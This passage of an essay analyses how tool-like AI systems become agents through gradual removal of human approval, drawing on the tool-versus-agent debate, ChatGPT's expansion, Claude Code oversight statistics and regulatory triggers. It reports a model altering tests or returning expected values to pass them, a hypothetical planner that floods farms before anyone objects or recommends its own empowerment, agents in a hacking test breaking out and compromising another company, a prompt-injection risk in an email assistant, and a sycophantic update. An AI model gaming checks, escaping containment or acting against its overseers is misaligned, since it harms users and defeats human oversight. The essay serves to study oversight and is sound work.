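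Even the boreholes don't require an agent in Karnofsky's sense. As in his response about data collection, a tool could recommend each site and a crew could drill it. The answer improves because the tests are chosen one after another, and a person can approve each one. If the problem needs ten thousand tests, those approvals become the bottleneck, and the argument about intelligence becomes the argument about cost again.

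### The proof that agents can match tools

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer. If acting doesn't help, the agent does as well as the tool, and if acting helps, it does better. Write T for all the ways a tool could behave and A for all the ways an agent could. Since A contains everything in T,

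highest score in A ≥ highest score in T

The inequality is correct for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but developers have to train their systems and may not reach the best possible version of either. For the inequality to hold between trained systems, Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead for the gains from experimenting to outweigh the losses.

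An invented example shows why the first condition matters. A tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. With a search engine, the same model would correct 10 of its 20 mistakes, but misleading pages would make it change 15 of its right answers to wrong ones. If it searches every time, it gets 75 right. If it has learned to search only where searching helps, it gets 90. The proof guarantees that this selective searching behaviour exists, but training may not produce it.

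The argument also requires that the score measure what people want. Suppose the town council's flood planner could open the sluices itself. Its highest-scoring option might be to flood the farms at night, before anyone objects, because U gives no weight to the farms. The agent would then score higher than a tool but produce a worse result by any sensible standard. The extra options in A include the ones that human approval was supposed to remove, so the proof can't show that agents serve their users better.

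### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise more than they compete. He accepts that people will build useful agents, but argues that most of the intelligence in such systems comes from predicting text in a fixed set of data. Training a large model takes an enormous number of small corrections, and a developer can't wait for the model to act in the world and receive a reward before each one. He estimates that in models like GPT-3.5, 99.9% of the computation went into the predictor, which a little further training turned into a chatbot. A share-trading agent built on GPT-4 would likewise be a very large predictor with a small adapter.

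Barak seems right about where language models get most of their knowledge, but a training stage that uses little computation can still add a great deal of ability. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one of its language models from about 16% to 71% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The training rewarded correct final answers, and the model learned to work through many steps to reach them. It could not have done this without the knowledge it already had from prediction, so the result supports both sides. The result does not support the idea that a model has to act in the world to become intelligent, because every step was text.

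Comparing the same model's scores with and without tools is a more direct test. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it reported results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The model got about 20% right by itself and about 25% with a web browser and the ability to run code. This is consistent with Gwern's view, although the gain is modest and some of it may come from finding answers online. Reading web pages and running calculations are also close to the short list of safe actions Karnofsky would allow a tool, and neither requires permission to change anything outside the model's own computer.

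Training on longer tasks has also had a drawback. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book against building superhuman AI, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked to write code that passed certain tests, the model sometimes returned the values the tests expected or changed the tests. The page attributes this to training that rewards cheating when it goes unnoticed. If that is correct, the training improved the model's scores while making it worse at doing what its users meant.

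Barak accepts that his reply doesn't refute the economic argument. He doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. If anything, his account makes agents look cheaper, because once a company has paid for the predictor, the adapter costs little. One more competitor can then afford to build an agent.

### A planner that recommends itself

The pressure to give a tool more agency might also come from the tool's own advice. Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool asked for the best plan has to find the most effective use of its owner's resources, including the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

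The plan need not be explicit about this. It might be a complicated scheme with the same effect, or one that makes people dependent on the tool's advice, as Armstrong also feared in *Tools versus agents*. The flood planner could make an honest case for controlling the sluices, because water can rise in minutes and the council meets once a month.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do some limited thing "and stop" would not set up an agent, since the agent would carry on. Another replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, even if the plan is to build an agent. This reply seems correct, but the tool's owner can still refuse the plan. Armstrong also writes that the tool is "motivated" to become an agent, which is more than his argument shows. Karnofsky's planner would rank building an agent first for the same reason that Google Maps ranks a motorway first.

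In Karnofsky's program, the list of possible actions is also fixed, so its programmers could leave out every plan that gives the program control of something, but they would find it much harder to leave out plans that merely make people depend on its advice. Armstrong admitted that his case was a toy example and that showing how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project. The case may matter in practice because the recommendation would often be good advice by the owner's own standards, and the owner would already have commercial reasons to accept it.

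### Changing the incentives

In 2012, Karnofsky had considered a version of the competitive argument in which teams racing for power launch an AGI as an agent to get ahead. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring the ordinary view that a computer shouldn't be allowed to act until people are very sure it will help, and would probably not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either. He concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

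That is a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, whose theory would have helped only those willing to use it. But it doesn't show that tools will win, since it assumes that some people will prefer agents. It also assumes that the danger comes from a few reckless builders. Gwern's argument applies to careful firms too, because each can find that a particular approval is no longer worth requiring.

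Liability can change that calculation. Suppose a firm spends $40 to review each change to a program, and skipping the review adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage to customers. The expected damage is $100 per change, so the review is worth having. But if the firm would pay for only a fifth of the damage, skipping the review saves it $40 and adds only $20 to what it expects to pay. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would keep the review even without a rule requiring human approval. Aguirre's proposal to make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable relies on this effect.

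The method fails when the damage exceeds what a firm could pay, or when nobody can trace it to its cause. In those cases, a law can require a person's approval. Competitors under the same law then face the same delay, so none loses business to another by waiting, though they may lose it to firms abroad. Neither approach prevents people from approving requests without reading them, since a firm that gains nothing from careful review will look for the quickest approver.

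### What firms did in 2025 and 2026

Developers have said openly that they want to build agents. The website If Anyone Builds It collects examples from 2025, including a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and a Microsoft developer conference devoted to agents. According to the website, companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Customer surveys are better evidence of what people use than these announcements, which show what the companies hoped to sell.

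*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. It defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots remained the most widely scaled kind of AI, at 47% of all respondents, while about two in ten were scaling agents across the organisation.

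If agents had a large and obvious advantage, it would probably show up in profits. In the survey, 37% of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before. This is weak evidence against Gwern, because the question covered all AI, firms may need years to reorganise their work, and competition could pass the gains on to customers. One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, so the wages that agents save have to be weighed against the cost of running them.

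The 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have worked out when a person has to check the output. This group had only 92 members, who reported their own success, so the survey can't show that either practice caused the profits. But it suggests that firms can adopt agents while keeping human checks, though Gwern's argument implies that this combination is temporary.

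The most detailed evidence on human checks comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

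Reviewing did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by automating:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

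Towards the end, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. Because the total number of changes had tripled, people were still reviewing more than twice as many as before. But the share that no person reviewed had risen from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes had grown roughly ninefold.

This is close to what Amdahl's law predicts. AI made writing code faster, reviewing became the bottleneck, and the company sent work around it, which didn't require anyone to be reckless. The study can't show how common this is, because it covers one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using AI. A stricter comparison, which removes changes that affected everybody in the same month, attributes to AI an increase of about 1.5 times per developer rather than 2.1.

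It is less clear whether the missing reviews mattered. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the reviewers had added little to those changes, as Gwern would expect. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. A rare security hole, the kind of harm that best justifies a review, might not show up for years.

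Reviewers may also move to different work instead of disappearing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked about the change, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards broader questions, such as a program's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. This resembles the specialisation Barak described, in which people decide what the software should do and AI checks the details. But half said that reviewing had become less useful for learning new ways to program, while 28% disagreed. If reviewers stop learning, they may become the kind of overseers Gwern sees no point in keeping.

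Developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up. AI review may still have helped, since the most overloaded developers may have been the most eager to try it. It is also unclear how much extra work AI-written code creates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. By contrast, He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but the time between the first human review and acceptance was about 20% longer.

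Organisations have responded in opposite ways to the pressure to remove human review. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM tells its coding agents that people must not review the code. Debian, which develops a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every change, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible. The incentive to remove the reviewer is therefore strong, but an organisation that cares enough about the failures can resist it.

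### Karnofsky's forecast

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In a 2023 discussion titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited him with foreseeing something like the chatbot boom so early, but thought that Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning those chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

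The evidence since then mostly supports that commenter. Karnofsky was right that very general systems could first reach the public as programs that answer questions, and that programmers could separate the answer from the action. In the McKinsey survey, chatbots are still more widely used than agents. Whether AGI itself will be a tool is still an open question, since people disagree about whether any existing system counts as AGI.

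But Karnofsky also expected this to continue because software usually runs as a tool, and that reason no longer holds. Yudkowsky's examples show that it was already doubtful in 2012, and the leading developers have since made agents a main goal. The separation Karnofsky relied on makes it easy to keep a model from acting, and just as easy to let it act once someone decides the approvals are too burdensome. A better forecast would have been that tools come first, and remain tools where mistakes would seriously harm whoever could remove the human approver.

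## How a tool-like design changes step by step

Companies usually remove human approval gradually. They let a system do one more thing without asking, see nothing go wrong, and do the same again a few months later. Gradual expansion, the growth of a system's abilities, permissions or uses through steps that each look small, can turn a tool into an agent even if nobody decided to build one.

Karnofsky's 2012 argument already contained a mild version of this gradual change. In the text reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggested giving a tool more autonomy over time, for example by letting it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly worked as intended. He was writing only about proposals to collect data, and he wanted the process to be experimental and specific to each domain. Within those limits the advice is reasonable, and it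 is roughly how a manager treats a new employee. But he set no point at which the tool should stop gaining autonomy, and the same reasoning would apply equally to sending emails or spending money.

Legal scholars call a related problem function creep. For example, the EU set up Eurodac to compare the fingerprints of asylum seekers, and later let police forces search it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change is contestable because people would have had grounds to dispute it if they had noticed it in time. Koops argues that function creep makes non-linear change look linear, and connects it with ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to undo.

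Function creep is a term of criticism, and Koops observes that authors had used it for years without explaining exactly what was wrong. Gradual expansion is a more neutral term here, covering growth in both what a system can do and what people use it for. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues against treating function creep as an exception, because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That seems right about general language models, which companies sell for uses that nobody has listed. Growth is also harder to detect in these models, because there is no written purpose to compare new uses against.

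### Seven routes

A lettings firm might use an AI assistant to draft replies to tenants who request repairs, with an employee reading and sending each one. This tool could become more agent-like in at least seven ways, and the firm would probably make several of these changes at once.

New permissions are the most visible change. The agency lets the assistant send routine replies itself, then lets it book plumbers for jobs under £200. Each permission looks harmless alone, but an assistant that can both read tenants' emails and send messages might follow an instruction hidden in one email and forward another tenant's bank details. As with Drexler's services, checking each permission separately would miss this risk.

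Memory between sessions, which Bengio and colleagues left out of their Scientist AI, lets a mistake in one conversation affect later ones. Memory can be simple to add. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that OpenAI had given its chatbot a tool for writing notes, which are then included in the text the model receives in later conversations. If the letting agency's assistant wrongly noted that a tenant never needs warning before a visit, the note would affect every later repair in that flat. ChatGPT lets users read and delete its notes, but this only helps users who check them.

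Longer tasks let a mistake spread further before anyone sees it. If an employee checks an assistant's work after every ten actions, a mistake in the first can spoil the next nine. If she checks only after 500, it can spoil 499, even though the assistant's permissions haven't changed.

Requiring fewer approvals saves time, which matters for the commercial reasons already described, but it also removes the person who could have refused an action. Of the routes from tool to agent, this one does the most to turn a system that advises into one that acts.

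Retraining can change what a model is able to do with the permissions it already has. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that combined an existing model's ability to interpret images with reinforcement learning, so that it could operate the buttons and menus on a screen as people do. A model that can't fill in forms can use a browser only for reading. If it is replaced with one that can, the new model can place orders through the same browser with the same permissions.

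Changes in the systems an assistant connects to can extend what it can do, even when its owner changes nothing. For example, an assistant might send repair requests to a plumbing firm, where a receptionist decides which to accept. If the firm then replaces the receptionist with software that accepts every request, the assistant can order repairs without anyone at the firm approving them.

People also find uses that the designer didn't plan. Staff at the letting agency may notice that the repair records show which tenants complain most, and start checking those records before renewing a lease. A more benign example is Codex, which OpenAI built as a coding agent for developers. By July 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than 1 million people were using it for work outside software development.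 OpenAI responded by putting the same technology into a product for office work.

### How a hundred reviews become five

Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions to organise a large repair, and an employee reviews them all. Each of the assistant's next six releases exempts 40% of the actions still under review. After the sixth, she reviews 100 × 0.6⁶, or about 5.

| Release | Actions newly exempt | Actions still reviewed | Total exempt |
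|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 22 | 78 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 87 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 92 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 95 |

A cautious manager might forbid any release that exempts more than half of the actions still under review. All six releases would pass, though together they exempt 95% of the original actions. If the manager applied the same limit to the total exempted since the start, the second release would break it. The releases also look smaller over time, because the first exempts 40 actions and the last only three.

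Tasks usually get longer at the same time, which hides the change from the employee. If each release also makes tasks 50% longer, a task takes about 1,139 actions after the sixth release, and she reviews about 53 of them. Since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, she gets only 10% fewer requests per task with each release, which she might hardly notice. Over the six releases, the number of unreviewed actions per task rises from zero to about 1,086.

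The evidence for each exemption can also be weaker than it looks. As a rule of thumb, n reviews without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. So 300 clean reviews show only that the rate is below 1%, and it takes about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. The estimate applies only to conditions like those of the reviews. A new model or a new permission can make the old record irrelevant, and once the reviews stop, people no longer collect new evidence.

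Step-by-step approval can fail even if every decision is careful, because the case for one step often relies on a safeguard that a later step removes. The letting agency might give the assistant a long memory because an employee reads every message before it goes out. A year later, a different manager might let the assistant send messages unread because its messages have been good so far. The assistant would then have both a long memory and permission to send unread messages, although neither manager had to decide whether to allow that combination.

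### ChatGPT from 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT is probably the best-documented example of gradual expansion, and it started close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025) and introduced it as a model that answers questions in a dialogue (OpenAI, 2022).

Browsing followed on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a first set of connections to other software. The browser could only retrieve pages. OpenAI excluded transactions such as submitting a form because they offered more openings for security and safety problems. Another plugin ran code in a sealed environment without internet access. Plugins from other companies could carry out transactions, and the announcement mentioned ordering food and booking flights. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards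 could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced memory on 13 February 2024. A June 2025 update to the post announced that ChatGPT would also draw on free users' recent conversations unless they switched this off. A person can check a list of saved notes much more easily than the influence of past conversations.

Computer use arrived on 23 January 2025, 22 months after the read-only browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in its own browser, so it could fill in forms and order groceries. OpenAI wrote that Operator turned AI "from a passive tool to an active participant". Operator was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and to hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details. The user had to watch it closely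 on email and financial sites. OpenAI also trained it to decline banking transactions.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (17 July 2025) announced that these abilities were now part of ChatGPT itself. The new version could run commands on its own virtual computer, read from apps such as Gmail, and repeat a finished task on a schedule. It still had to ask before taking consequential actions. OpenAI acknowledged that its overall risk was higher than Operator's, and expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users. The post called this the first time that users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. That seems inconsistent with the food orders of 2023, unless orders placed through a partner's software don't count. Even OpenAI seems unable to easily say when ChatGPT became an agent.

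In 2026, ChatGPT began to work unattended for long periods. On 22 April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared team agents that run in the cloud and keep working while their users are away. ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. It can work on a project for hours and start tasks on a schedule or in response to an event while the user is away. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) noted that an earlier agent mode in OpenAI's browser had tended to stop after a few minutes.

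Operator had a fixed rule requiring user approval for significant actions, whereas users of the later ChatGPT Work decide when it needs their approval. Other models also review important actions before they happen. This review is an additional layer of protection, as OpenAI describes it, but it may be the only review if the user has exempted an action from approval and isn't watching.

OpenAI openly announced each of these steps and described many of the risks. It also reassessed the product at least once, when it decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added corresponding safeguards. But it replaced the ban on submitting forms with an approval requirement, and later gave users more say over approvals, even though submitting a form is no less consequential than it was in 2023. ChatGPT Work is a moderate improvement on the workspace agents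 of April, but a different kind of system from the chatbot of 2022.

### What users do with their approvals

How much supervision remains depends on the users as well as the developer. The most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 18 February 2026), which studied the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and the use of Anthropic's models in other companies' software.

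The median Claude Code run, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users had different projects.

The growth was smooth, without the jumps one would expect when Anthropic released new models if better models were the only cause. Part of the growth probably came from users trusting the agent with larger tasks and from improvements to the surrounding software. This is a problem for any safety rule that applies only when a new model comes out, because people can give an agent more freedom while the model stays the same.

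By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee its work, but they do so by watching and being ready to step in instead of approving each action.

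The figures fit that account, but they don't show that watching protects as well as approving. Users who watch often interrupt only after the agent has acted, which is too late if it has deleted something that has no copy. The most common reasons for interrupting were also mostly practical. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed them.

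Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions in other companies' software. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. About 0.8% of all actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task of 1,139 actions would include about nine irreversible ones. These estimates come from Anthropic's own model, which sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions involving people are probably lower. The company also can't see whether someone checks the result later.

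The agent's own pauses also provide some supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 11% of its pauses, it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because that would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is probably right about reversible changes to code that people can test before release. It concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. The case for requiring advance approval remains strong for irreversible actions, which are few enough that the requirement would cause little friction.

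In all of these changes, people chose to give the system more freedom. In July 2026, by contrast, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke out onto the internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Gradual expansion doesn't explain the breakout well, because nobody had granted the agents that access, though it may help explain why a company was running so many capable agents.

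### Judging the total change

The simplest remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline instead of with the previous version. For its baseline, the letting agency records what the assistant could do at the start, how long its tasks were and how many actions a person reviewed.

When the limit is reached, a workable compromise is to move the baseline only after a full assessment of the whole system. If the baseline never moved, every release after the second would break the limit and people would learn to ignore the warning. But if it moved whenever a manager approved a release, the agency would again be judging single steps. With a limit of half the reviews, the six releases would trigger three full assessments, at the second, fourth and sixth.

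Medicine shows what can happen without this. In the US, a company can often sell a medical device by showing that it is similar enough to one already on the market, which may itself have qualified by comparison with an older one. DePuy's ASR hip implant reached patients this way without a clinical trial of its own, and the company recalled it in 2010 because so many had failed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now offers another approach for software that uses AI. Since a 2022 change in the law, the agency can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and their benefits and risks. Under FDA guidance, the plan should also describe the cumulative effect of all the changes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. For instance, a program that looks for strokes on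 brain scans might be allowed to learn from a new make of scanner, provided that it still finds a specified percentage of strokes.

This directly addresses the problem of the total change, because the regulator sees all the planned steps before the first one is taken. An agent's developer could do the same by listing which approvals it intends to drop, on what evidence, and where it will stop. If the plan required a person to always review at least 20 of the 100 actions, the fourth release could not go ahead. But the method suits a device with one intended use and a measurable error rate. Nobody could write such a plan for every use of a general assistant, and a plan can't cover uses the developer fails to foresee.

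The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job, undergoes a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. A series of small changes may escape the rule, however, if each one leaves compliance unaffected when examined alone. The rule also doesn't apply to an ordinary office assistant, however many permissions it is given, unless someone puts it to a high-risk use.

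The Act has a separate test for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is easy to check, but training computation is the wrong measure for gradual expansion. Adding a scaffold, a memory or a new permission takes no training computation, and a short round of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability. If regulators judged each modification separately, a model could also go through six rounds of training that each used 20% of the original computation, 120% in total, without crossing the threshold.

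Some developers' safety policies have dealt more directly with the accumulation of small changes. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation (a measure that also counts better methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated further training and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from the same year, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of such progress. These rules would prompt a new assessment after many small improvements to a model, but not after a user switches on automatic approval.

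OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, comes closer because it also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they mean an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applies. A new permission could count as such a change. But the company decides which changes are significant, and it judges each one separately. A better trigger for new tests would consider all the changes since the last report together. All these policies are also voluntary, so a company under pressure can rewrite the trigger instead of running the test.

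Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer would pay for damage even if nobody could show that the developer was careless. A court would look at the system as it was when it did the damage, so nobody would have to judge each of the steps that led to it.

A sharp threshold, though, gives a developer a strong reason to avoid crossing it, or to appear not to have crossed it, but little reason to hold back earlier releases. Suppose each of six releases adds $30,000 a year to the expected damage, and the developer pays a quarter of the damage under ordinary liability. After five releases, it expects to pay $37,500 of the $150,000. If the sixth gives the system all three properties, the developer becomes liable for the whole $180,000. It might therefore skip the sixth release, or add a meaningless approval button and argue that the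 system isn't autonomous. Liability that rose with each property would avoid this jump.

Liability would still be hard to assign when the autonomy comes from several parties. A developer supplies the model, the letting agency connects it to its bank account, and an employee turns off the approvals. Courts routinely divide the damages in such cases, but only if there are records of who changed what.

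Keep the Future Human also proposes proving properties of programs mathematically, for example that a person can always shut a program down. Engineers can currently do this only for short programs and simple properties. That might be enough for a small piece of software that sits around the model and blocks payments above a limit, whatever the model proposes. The proof would still hold however much the model was retrained, but engineers would have to redo it if a later release changed the software itself.

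### Holding a limit and pulling back

Companies sometimes keep a product's limits as they expand it, or remove abilities they have added. When OpenAI moved its Operator agent into ChatGPT, the new version could do much more, but OpenAI still trained the model to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. In July 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing for about three months after it had sometimes displayed the full text of paywalled articles.

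In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, which had each looked beneficial alone but may together have caused the problem. Approving changes one step at a time invites this kind of failure, even at a company with strong reasons to avoid it. The update was easy to undo because the old version still existed and nobody's work depended on the flattery.

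Going back is harder once an organisation has adapted. If a review takes one minute, the letting agency's employee spends 100 minutes per task at the start and five after the sixth release. By then the agency has given her other work, so it would have to hire someone to restore the reviews. This is the ratchet that Koops mentions, and it is a good reason to test occasionally whether an organisation could still work under the old rules.

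The pauses of 2026 were larger but had other causes. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after someone demonstrated a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages up to 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. It released the model on 9 July and launched ChatGPT Work the same day, so the delay hardly slowed the move towards long unattended tasks.

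These cases show that a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone would withdraw a model because of a slow loss of human approval, since no single event would prompt the decision. Perez makes a similar point about that summer and autumn's proposals to slow development, which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, and later several chief executives, backed. The proposals concern how fast companies develop new abilities and do not settle who may stop a system that is already running.

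People seldom stop an AI system that is causing harm. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. The true share may be lower, because harm that somebody stops early is less likely to enter the records. Where a stop would have been possible, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic and social harm mostly lacked the legal authority. Of the 40 laws and other instruments on AI he surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system, and none fully sets out when it may start again.
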